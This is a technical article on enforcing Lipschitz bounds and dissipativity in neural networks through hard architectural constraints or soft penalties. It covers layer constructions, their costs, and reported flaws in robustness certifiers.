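# Hard constraints and soft penalties for Lipschitz bounds and dissipativity in neural networks

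## Lipschitz bounds, dissipativity, and the two ways to enforce them

Training fits a neural network to data but puts little limit on how the network behaves elsewhere. An image classifier may change its answer when an attacker alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. A network that predicts the next state of a fluid may produce values that grow without bound when it runs on its own predictions for thousands of steps. Two kinds of condition rule out such behaviour. A Lipschitz bound caps the factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input. Dissipativity, an idea from control theory and dynamical systems, limits how much energy, or a quantity analogous to energy, a system can build up over time.

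A designer can impose either condition with a hard constraint or a soft penalty. A hard constraint means building the network so that no setting of its parameters violates the condition. A soft penalty is a term in the training loss that penalizes violations without ruling them out. The choice affects what anyone can prove about the finished network and how well the network can fit its data.

### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

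A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works. The bars stand for Euclidean length. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down a more general form of this inequality in 1864, in a study of Fourier series, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount. The function 2x has Lipschitz constant 2 and sin x has 1, while x² has none on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit. A map with a constant below 1 brings any two points closer together, which makes it a contraction.

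The Lipschitz constant of a linear map x ↦ Wx is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For Euclidean length, this is the largest singular value of W, also called the spectral norm. A smooth nonlinear function is approximately linear near each point, with the Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives at that point, in place of W. The function's Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm over all inputs.

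A standard feedforward network alternates linear layers, which multiply by a weight matrix and add a constant vector, with activation functions, which bend each coordinate separately. The added constants cancel in f(x) − f(y), so they do not matter here. Two common activations, tanh and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), have Lipschitz constant 1. The sigmoid often appears in the literature with a constant of 1 as well, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that its exact value is 1/4. Constants multiply when functions follow one another, since

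‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖.

Applying this layer by layer shows that the Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers (the product bound). With tanh or ReLU activations, the bound is the product of the operator norms of the weight matrices.

A tiny network from Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, shows the calculation. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

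h₁ = tanh(−x − 1), h₂ = tanh(−x + 1), y = −h₁ + h₂ − 0.5.

The first layer has weights −1 and −1, and the output layer has weights −1 and 1, so each has operator norm √(1 + 1) = √2. The product bound is therefore 2. The network is small enough that we can also calculate its true Lipschitz constant. The slope of y at x is tanh′(−x − 1) − tanh′(−x + 1), a difference of two numbers between 0 and 1, so its absolute value is always below 1. Its maximum is about 0.93, near x = −1. The product bound is larger because it uses only each layer's norm, which does not account for the two hidden neurons always moving in the same direction and the output layer subtracting one from the other.

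In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. A grid search over the inputs still works with up to about five input dimensions, and Scaman and Virmaux used one as a baseline. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed that for two other common norms, it is hard even to approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension. For three-layer networks, approximating the constant within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025).

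These are worst-case results, so good upper bounds are still possible for particular networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) computes bounds by solving a convex optimisation problem, and on networks for recognising handwritten digits these bounds nearly equal the true constant. The product bound takes much less computation but is often much too large. Either kind of bound can serve as a certificate, a computed quantity that proves a property of the finished network. If the constant is at most 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2, so a classifier cannot change its answer if its winning score leads by a wide enough margin.

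### Two meanings of dissipativity

The word "dissipative" has two established meanings, and papers on neural networks use both, often without mentioning the other.

The control-theory meaning goes back to a pair of papers that Jan Willems published in 1972. It concerns a system with an input u, an internal state x and an output y. In his later tutorial, Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, starts from two functions. The supply rate s(u, y) is the rate at which some quantity flows into the system from outside. The storage V(x), which may not be negative, is the amount that the system holds in state x. The system is dissipative with respect to s if, between any two times t₁ < t₂,

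V(x(t₂)) − V(x(t₁)) ≤ ∫ s(u(t), y(t)) dt, with the integral running from t₁ to t₂.

The storage can never grow by more than the supply. In Willems's leading example, an electrical circuit, the supply rate is voltage times current at the terminals, the storage is the energy in the capacitor and the inductor, and the resistors dissipate the rest of the supplied energy as heat. *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis* (Hughes and Branford, 2021) gives an equivalent definition, taken from the 1972 papers, that does not assume a storage function. A system is dissipative exactly when, from every initial state, there is a finite limit to how much supply can be extracted from it.

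If V is differentiable, checking the inequality does not require solving for the trajectories. The inequality holds if the rate of change of V, which follows from the equations of motion, is at most s(u, y) for each state and input. Because this condition applies to individual points, an architecture can guarantee it everywhere or a loss function can test it at samples.

The supply rate is a free choice, and different choices give familiar properties. With s = 0 the storage can never increase, so V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state whose decrease proves stability or boundedness. With s = uᵀy the system is passive, as the circuit is. The choice s = γ²‖u‖² − ‖y‖² limits amplification. For a system that moves in discrete steps, the dissipation inequality in *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (2026) becomes V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t))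 ≤ s(u(t), y(t)). Adding it up over time and dropping the final storage, which is not negative, leaves

Σ‖y(t)‖² ≤ γ² Σ‖u(t)‖² + V(x(0)).

The output's energy is therefore at most γ² times the input's energy, plus a term for what the system had stored at the start. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) uses the continuous-time version of this supply rate to state performance requirements for control loops that contain a neural network.

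The other meaning comes from the study of chaotic and turbulent systems, which often run with no external input. Here a system is dissipative if it has an absorbing set: a fixed bounded region that all trajectories from any bounded set of starting points enter within some finite time and never leave again. Li, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems*, work with systems du/dt = F(u), where u is now the state, that satisfy

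½ d/dt ‖u‖² ≤ α − β‖u‖², with α ≥ 0 and β > 0.

Far from the origin, the right-hand side is negative, so ‖u‖ decreases. Solving the inequality gives ‖u(t)‖² ≤ α/β + (‖u(0)‖² − α/β)e^(−2βt), so for any ε > 0 the ball of radius √(α/β + ε) is an absorbing set. The same argument works with a general Lyapunov function in place of ‖u‖². In *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees* (2024), the bounded region is a level set of a Lyapunov function learned together with the dynamics.

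An absorbing set does not keep neighbouring trajectories together. For example, the one-dimensional system du/dt = u − u³ satisfies the dissipativity inequality with α = β = 1, so every trajectory converges to the interval from −1 to 1. But trajectories that start at 0.001 and −0.001 settle at 1 and −1 respectively. Weather-like systems also combine local instability with overall boundedness, which a contraction cannot reproduce.

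### A Lipschitz bound as a dissipation inequality

Lipschitz bounds and input-output dissipativity are closer than they look. Take two inputs to a function, write Δu for their difference and Δy for the difference of the outputs, and square the Lipschitz inequality. The result is

L²‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 0.

The left side is the supply rate for a gain of L, with differences between signals in place of the signals. A feedforward network has no memory, so its dissipation inequality has no storage term and only requires that the supply rate is never negative. A function is therefore L-Lipschitz exactly when it is incrementally dissipative (dissipative in the differences between two runs) with respect to this supply rate. For systems with memory, *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Models for Nonlinear Distributed Control* (2024) gives the corresponding definition, with a storage function that depends on the states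 of both trajectories.

A function can have finite gain without having finite incremental gain. For example, u·sin u is never larger in size than u, so it has gain 1 in the ordinary sense, but its slope grows without limit, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

The energy view also yields better bounds than multiplying norms, because it allows a different measure of change at each layer. In the tanh network above, we can measure a change in the hidden layer by (Δh₁ − Δh₂)². Since Δh₁ and Δh₂ have the same sign and neither exceeds Δx in size, the first layer satisfies (Δx)² − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)² ≥ 0. For the output layer, Δy = Δh₂ − Δh₁, so (Δh₁ − Δh₂)² − (Δy)² = 0. Adding these cancels the hidden terms and leaves (Δx)² − (Δy)² ≥ 0, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 1, compared with 2 from multiplying norms. Pauli and colleagues prove the general version with the same telescoping sum and use matrix inequalities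 to find the right measure for each layer.

### Hard and soft on a single weight

An example with one weight w shows how penalties and constraints differ. Suppose the training loss is (w − 3)² and the requirement is w ≤ 1. Without the requirement, the loss is smallest at w = 3. Under the constraint, the best choice is w = 1.

One way to make this constraint hard is to write w = 1 − v² and train v instead. Every value of v then gives an allowed w, and the loss is lowest at v = 0. Another is to take ordinary gradient steps on w and reset it to 1 whenever a step carries it past 1. From w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, which is reset to 1, and it stays there. Brau and colleagues describe the first approach for whole layers, where a fixed formula turns any matrix of free parameters into one with operator norm at most 1. For learned dynamics, *ECO* (2025) has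 a final projection layer that moves any output that violates the dissipativity condition into the allowed set.

Now replace the constraint by a penalty on the square of the excess and minimise

(w − 3)² + λ·max(0, w − 1)².

For w above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 2 for λ = 1, 1.2 for λ = 9 and 1.02 for λ = 99. It stays above 1 for every finite λ because, at w = 1, the squared penalty has slope 0 while the loss has slope −4, so a small enough violation always lowers their sum.

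A linear penalty λ·max(0, w − 1) has slope λ from the boundary onwards. When λ ≥ 4, this slope offsets the slope of the loss, and the minimum is exactly at w = 1. Such a penalty is called exact in optimisation theory. The threshold 4 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable loss falls as the limit on w rises. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the general rule that the coefficient should exceed every multiplier in the problem. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) calls the threshold the "least exact penalty parameter".

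Many training losses penalise the size of a quantity instead of its excess over a limit. Here that would mean minimising (w − 3)² + λw, which gives w = 3 − λ/2.

| λ | Squared penalty on the excess | Linear penalty on the excess | Penalty on w itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 99 | 1.02 | 1 | −46.5 |

The last column hits the target only at λ = 4. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to this kind of penalty because its coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a constraint level, so finding an acceptable value can take repeated full training runs. They exempt penalties on the excess over the bound. They also give a problem in which no coefficient works. Minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but the penalised objective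 cos x + c·sin x has its minimum at π/2 for c below 1 and at 0 for c above 1, never in between.

An exact penalty puts the minimum in that example in the right place, but gradient descent may not reach it. With ε = 0.6, adding 3·max(0, sin x − 0.6) puts the lowest point at arcsin 0.6. If gradient descent starts above x ≈ 1.25, however, it moves away from that point and stops at π/2, where sin x is 1. Training a neural network is a much larger non-convex problem, so an exact penalty doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum. This is the reason for the usual view, found in *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026), that soft enforcement guarantees nothing during training or in use, while hard enforcement covers all of the model's outputs. That view is right about the penalty alone, but it leaves out what checking the trained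 model can add.

### Three questions to ask of any method

A method may control the true Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on it, or the slopes at sample points. The true constant always lies between the largest sampled slope and the upper bound. In the tanh network, the slope is 0 at x = 0 and about 0.41 in size at x = 2, while the true constant is 0.93 and the product bound is 2. Sampling only those two points would give an estimate of about 0.41, less than half the true value. Reducing the product bound to 0.5 would force the true constant to be at most 0.5, but reducing the slopes at the two samples would not guarantee any such limit. Similarly, a loss term can test the dissipativity inequality at some states, but a proof has to cover all of them.

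A hard constraint guarantees the bound before training starts. With a penalty on a computable upper bound, the guarantee comes after training, when the designer computes the bound on the finished network. The computed value is certified even if it misses the target. The weight that ended at 1.02, for example, violates w ≤ 1 but provably satisfies w ≤ 1.02. A penalty on sampled slopes gives no guarantee unless a separate method supplies an upper bound afterwards.

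A bound may cover every possible input, a bounded region, or only the data. The function x² has Lipschitz constant 2 between −1 and 1 but no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole real line, so a guarantee for a region doesn't extend to inputs outside it. Similarly, Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint that holds on the training data need not hold on new data. Enforcement can also differ by region within one model. Li and colleagues use a soft penalty at states drawn from a shell outside the region of their training data, and impose a hard constraint on predictions farther out.

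## Layers whose operator norm is bounded by construction

If every weight matrix in a network has operator norm at most 1, and every activation has Lipschitz constant at most 1, then the product bound for the whole network is at most 1. Multiplying the output by L gives a bound of L instead. A hard constraint on the network therefore reduces to a hard constraint on each layer, and about a dozen methods now impose it. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven of them on the same architecture and hardware in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, and newer ones have appeared since.

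A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how they differ:

W = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

The singular values of W are 2.288 and 0.874, the square roots of the eigenvalues 3 + √5 and 3 − √5 of WᵀW. W stretches vectors in one direction by a factor of 2.288 and shrinks vectors in the perpendicular direction to 0.874 of their length. The methods have to reduce the larger value to 1, and they differ mostly in what they do to the smaller one.

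### Dividing by the spectral norm

Spectral normalisation, the most direct method, replaces W with W/‖W‖. Here it divides W by 2.288, which leaves singular values of 1 and 0.382. Gradient descent still updates the unconstrained matrix W, and the network does the division on each forward pass.

The program estimates the norm of W by power iteration. It starts from a vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and takes ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ as the estimate. Each multiplication stretches v most along the direction that W stretches most, so v turns towards that direction. Starting from v = (1, 0), the estimate is 2 before any iteration, 2.2804 after one and 2.2881 after two, while the true norm is 2.2882. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so the program can keep v between steps. According to Prach and colleagues, one iteration per step is then enough.

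In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018), Gouk, Frank and colleagues instead train W itself and restore the constraint after each gradient step, as in the earlier example with a single weight. The simplest reset divides W by its norm if the norm exceeds 1 and otherwise leaves W unchanged. The layer can therefore end up with a norm below 1, which plain spectral normalisation does not allow. The closest allowed matrix to W would keep the singular value 0.874 and lower only 2.288, to 1, but finding it takes a full singular value decomposition.

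Gouk and colleagues also constrain two operator norms that can be computed without iteration. If vectors are measured by the sum of their absolute entries, the operator norm of a matrix is its largest absolute column sum, which is 2 for W. If they are measured by their largest absolute entry, it is the largest absolute row sum, which is 3. Both values are exact, but bounding these norms limits different kinds of perturbation than bounding the Euclidean norm does.

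### Why the smaller singular values matter

Backpropagation computes an early layer's gradient by multiplying by the transposed weight matrix of every later layer, and each singular value below 1 shrinks part of the gradient. The total shrinkage depends on how the weak directions of successive layers line up, but determinants give a limit that holds for any alignment. The normalised matrix W/2.288 has determinant 0.382, so ten such layers, with any rotations in between, multiply areas by 0.382¹⁰, or about 0.000066. At least one direction must therefore shrink to less than 1% of its length, and the early layers learn very little from errors in that direction.

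The forward pass loses range in the same way, and the true Lipschitz constant of a deep stack can be well below the certified bound. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, fitted the line y = 50x with a spectrally normalised network under different limits on its Lipschitz bound. The error reached zero only at a limit of about 100, although 50 should have been enough.

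Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, which makes all its singular values 1, so it preserves the length of every vector and every gradient. Activations can also attenuate gradients. ReLU passes nothing back through a neuron whose input is negative, so designers of 1-Lipschitz networks often use MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs and therefore only reorders the gradient. (The choice of activation also affects which functions such a network can approximate.)

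### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

Björck iteration turns a matrix into the nearest orthogonal one by repeating the update

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)).

The update replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from W/2.288, the singular value 1 stays fixed, while 0.382 goes to 0.545, 0.737, 0.905, 0.987 and then 0.9997. The matrix converges to [[0.949, 0.316], [−0.316, 0.949]], a rotation by about 18 degrees. Implementations rescale the matrix first because the iteration would diverge from W itself, where 2.288 goes to −2.558, then to 4.535, and keeps growing in magnitude.

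Three iterations are often enough in training, and around 15 are typical for the finished network, according to the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024). Stopping early leaves some singular values too small, which weakens gradients, but the Lipschitz bound still holds because each iteration maps a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, which never exceeds 1 for positive s. The same update is a gradient step on the Parseval penalty, a soft method.

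Other constructions start from a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning one with Aᵀ = −A. Any free matrix θ gives one through A = θ − θᵀ. The Cayley transform

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is then always orthogonal, and so is the matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

With θ = W, the skew-symmetric matrix is A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. The Cayley transform gives a rotation of 90 degrees, and the exponential gives a rotation of one radian, about 57 degrees, in the opposite direction. Neither is close to W, because θ − θᵀ discards the symmetric part of θ, including its diagonal. This does no harm in training, because gradient descent adjusts θ until Q fits the data. Both formulas produce only matrices with determinant 1, so they exclude reflections.

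Truncating the exponential series can violate the norm bound. In this example, stopping after A² gives a matrix of norm 1.118, while stopping after A⁴ gives 0.994. Implementations therefore limit the size of A and use more terms in the finished network than during training.

### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, found a rescaling (AOL) that needs no iteration. Let rᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. For any vector z,

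‖Wz‖² = Σᵢⱼ (WᵀW)ᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ (zᵢ² + zⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ rᵢzᵢ².

The inequality follows from 2|zᵢzⱼ| ≤ zᵢ² + zⱼ². Setting zᵢ = xᵢ/√rᵢ turns the right-hand side into ‖x‖², so dividing column i of W by √rᵢ gives a matrix with norm at most 1.

In the example, WᵀW = [[4, 2], [2, 2]], so the row sums are 6 and 4. Dividing the columns of W by √6 and 2 gives singular values of 1 and 0.408. The norm is exactly 1 here because WᵀW has no negative entries. It can be lower in larger matrices with mixed signs.

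| Construction | Matrix | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| None | [[2, 1], [0, 1]] | 2.288, 0.874 |
| Spectral normalisation | [[0.874, 0.437], [0, 0.437]] | 1, 0.382 |
| AOL | [[0.816, 0.5], [0, 0.5]] | 1, 0.408 |
| Orthogonalisation (Björck) | [[0.949, 0.316], [−0.316, 0.949]] | 1, 1 |

AOL is only slightly better than spectral normalisation on this fixed matrix, but the difference is larger in a trained network. If the columns of W are orthogonal, WᵀW is diagonal and AOL rescales each column to length 1. Prach and Lampert report that training brings the matrices close to orthogonal.

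### Layers that include the activation

Many modern networks use skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Gouk and colleagues note that if g has Lipschitz constant L, then x + g(x) can have a constant as large as 1 + L, so the layer's constant can exceed 1 even when L is small.

The convex potential layer (CPL), which *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduced, keeps the skip connection but subtracts a term with a special form:

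f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU or another activation with slopes between 0 and 1. The Jacobian of this layer is I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀSW, where S is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes. WᵀSW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The subtracted term alone can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, but the skip connection offsets it.

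With the example W and ReLU, the Jacobian has singular values of 1 and 0.708 when both neurons are active, and both values are 1 when neither is. The smallest singular value across the four activation patterns is 0.618, which occurs when only the second neuron is active. An ordinary ReLU layer passes back no gradient when both neurons are inactive.

CPL still requires computing ‖W‖, usually by power iteration. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) replaces this norm with row sums like those of AOL, plus trainable scaling factors. The Sandwich layer has no skip connection and places the activation between two matrices, Aᵀσ(Bx + b), both obtained from a single Cayley transform. SLL and Sandwich both come from matrix inequalities that use the fact that the activation never decreases, like those that lowered the bound for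 the tanh network from 2 to 1.

It is unclear whether this extra machinery helps. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) constrain only the product of layer norms but change the activation, replacing each input x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The squares of the two slopes sum to 1, so the activation preserves the length of any small change. They report a lower classification loss than Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL at most of the Lipschitz bounds they tested. Their result suggests that the product bound is loose partly because of the activations usually used with it.

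### Training directly on the orthogonal matrices

All the orthogonal constructions so far compute Q from free parameters on every forward pass and differentiate through that computation on every backward pass. Another option is to start with an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step moves the matrix off it.

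Suppose the current weight is the identity matrix and the gradient G of the loss happens to equal [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. An ordinary step of size 0.1 gives I − 0.1G = [[0.8, −0.1], [0, 0.9]], whose singular values are 0.922 and 0.781. A manifold step has two stages:

1. Remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface. For a weight Q, the remaining part is g = G − Q·sym(QᵀG), where sym(B) is (B + Bᵀ)/2. Here this leaves g = [[0, 0.5], [−0.5, 0]].
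2. Move along the surface with Q ← Q·exp(−0.1·Qᵀg). Since Qᵀg is skew-symmetric, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with Q. Here the new weight is a rotation by 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees.

Computing the matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, which long kept this approach out of large certified networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, made it practical by noticing that large models train with small learning rates, so the matrix A in the exponential is small and a few terms of the series are enough. Their program uses I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, adds terms for larger A, and computes the full exponential only when the norm is 1 or more. Each update then needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

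Truncation leaves a small error at every step. For a two-by-two rotation with A at the 0.05 threshold, the three-term series gives a norm of about 1.0000002, so ten thousand such steps would raise the norm by 0.2%. To stop this drift, Hu and colleagues compute a singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of each weight matrix once per epoch and replace the matrix with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal one.

They also wanted to use Lookahead, a training technique that periodically averages the current weights with earlier ones, but the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. So they instead add up the small skew-symmetric updates since the last average, halve the sum, and apply its exponential to the earlier weights.

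### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image. It is a linear map, so it has a matrix, but the matrix is usually too large to work with. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels (64 numbers per pixel), the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536, although a 3 × 3 kernel contains only 36,864 weights.

Some early work on spectral normalisation reshaped the kernel into a small matrix and normalised that instead of the full convolution. Gouk and colleagues show that the norm of the reshaped kernel can be far from the norm of the convolution. For example, a single-channel 3 × 3 kernel of ones has norm 3 when reshaped into a 1 × 9 matrix, but the convolution multiplies a constant image by 9, so dividing the kernel by 3 still leaves a convolution with norm 3. Gouk and colleagues instead run power iteration on the convolution itself. They multiply by its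 matrix with a forward pass through the layer and by the transpose with a backward pass, so they never have to build the matrix.

Making a convolution orthogonal takes more work. Some methods operate on the kernel:

- AOL calculates its row sums directly from the kernel's entries.
- Block orthogonal convolution parameterisation (BCOP) builds a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 small matrices, after making each of them orthogonal with Björck iteration.
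- Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the exponential series to the convolution, so A² becomes two convolutions in a row, A³ three, and so on.

Other methods work in the frequency domain. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, and a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges acts on each wave separately. For every frequency, it multiplies the c channel values by a c × c matrix of complex numbers. The convolution has norm at most 1 exactly when all these matrices do, so any construction for ordinary matrices can handle convolutions one frequency at a time. The Cayley transform and layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) both work this way. LOT computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) for a free matrix V. But a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, and transforming the result back would generally give a kernel as large as the image. Each layer therefore does the multiplication in the frequency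 domain, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse.

According to Brau and colleagues, no known version of manifold steps acts directly on kernels. LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about wrap-around convolutions on a single channel. If the kernel is small compared with the image, the convolution preserves all distances only when the kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of them by one pixel in each direction, and mixes back with Rᵀ. The shifts preserve length because they only rearrange numbers, and they spread information further across the image with each layer.

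### What the constructions cost

Prach and colleagues counted the operations each layer needs. In the table, c is the number of channels, k the kernel width, s the image width and t the number of inner iterations.

| Layer | Work on the weights in training | Extra work per input at inference |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | c³k⁴ | None |
| BCOP | c³kt + c³k³ | None |
| CPL | s²c²k² | A second convolution |
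| SLL | c³k⁴ | A second convolution |
| SOC | c²k²t | Several more convolutions |
| Cayley | s²c³ | Fourier transforms |
| LOT | 4s²c³t | Fourier transforms |

Constraining the weights takes the same amount of computation for any batch size, so larger batches need less of it per image. At inference the weights are fixed, so the program can compute the constrained weights once and store them. AOL and BCOP then run as fast as ordinary convolutions. SOC does not get this speedup because it evaluates the exponential series on each input.

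Prach and colleagues also measured training times on an A100 GPU, with networks of 1.5 to 100 million parameters. CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. AOL and SLL were nearly as fast as ordinary convolutions in small networks but slower in large ones, where the c³ term matters more. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower. The largest LOT model did not fit into 80 GB of memory.

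AOL, CPL and SLL layers can all shrink gradients, but in the same experiments Prach and colleagues found no sign that they suffered more from vanishing gradients than orthogonal layers did. Layers with a built-in skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally performed better than the rest. The determinant calculation shows that gradients can shrink severely in a deep stack of poorly conditioned matrices, but training seems to avoid the most severe shrinkage in networks of this size.

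LipNeXt has since brought the time per training epoch for a large model into the range of much smaller ones. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, Hu and colleagues measured 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch for a LipNeXt model with 1 billion parameters. BRONet, which builds orthogonal layers in the frequency domain, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. LiResNet, which uses power iteration and penalises the resulting bound, took 5.3 minutes with 51 million.

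Part of the gain comes from number formats. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that modern GPUs process quickly. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format, so it needed 32 bits. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which GPUs handle less efficiently. The architectures also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the manifold steps.

### Where the guarantee can fail in a running program

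The proofs behind these layers assume exact real numbers and exact norms, but programs only approximate them. Power iteration estimates the norm as ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, the stretch of one vector, which can never exceed the true norm. Dividing by an estimate that is too low leaves a norm above 1. For W, dividing by the one-step estimate of 2.2804 leaves a norm of 1.0035. The product bound for 100 such layers would be 1.41, and certificates that assume a constant of 1 could be too generous by the same factor. In the unlucky case that the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to the most-stretched direction, the estimate for W would stay at 0.874.

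Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW and repeats this step on the result. After n rounds, it takes the Frobenius norm of the final matrix and extracts the 2ⁿ-th root. Each round squares the spectral norm exactly, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the root is a valid upper bound and a sound certificate after any number of rounds. For W it gives 2.449 without any rounds, 2.300 after one and 2.2884 after two.

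*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the published certifier code for globally robust networks (GloRo) by Klas Leino and colleagues. That code certifies an input if the winning score leads every other score by more than ε times a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two scores. Tobler and colleagues found the flaws while writing their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

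The GloRo code estimates a layer's operator norm by power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of the iterated vector v whenever it normalises v. If the layer's weights are tiny, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length itself, so v shrinks with every iteration and the estimated norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code estimates a norm of about 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

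Tobler and colleagues turned this into an attack. They trained an ordinary classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits, with no protection against small perturbations. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. With ReLU these changes cancel, so the network computes the same function as before, but the estimated Lipschitz constants drop sharply. The GloRo code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images at a perturbation size of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

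Another flaw is that when the code compares the highest score with the others, it excludes every score equal to the highest instead of just the predicted class's score. If all scores are equal, no score is left to compare, and the code certifies the input at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for three image classifiers. The remaining flaw is a rounding error. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant is 0, and the code certifies everything.

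The verified certifier avoids all three flaws. The Dafny proof covers the routine that compares the scores, which rules out the mistake with ties, and Gram iteration in exact fractions avoids the other two. The certifier rounds intermediate matrices to 16 decimal places to limit the size of the fractions, and adds a bound on the rounding error to the result. On an MNIST model trained normally for robustness, it certified 95.74% of test images at a perturbation size of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. So the flaws hardly mattered for an honestly trained model, but someone could exploit them by supplying a model with manipulated weights. The exact arithmetic is slow, and computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST model and 19 hours for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each certificate afterwards took about 8 milliseconds.

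Even this certifier has a gap, because its proof assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for inputs where rounding inside the network makes a certificate false. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, he found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter. In the 16-bit format float16, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which keeps three fewer binary digits than float16 and so makes rounding errors about eight times larger. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

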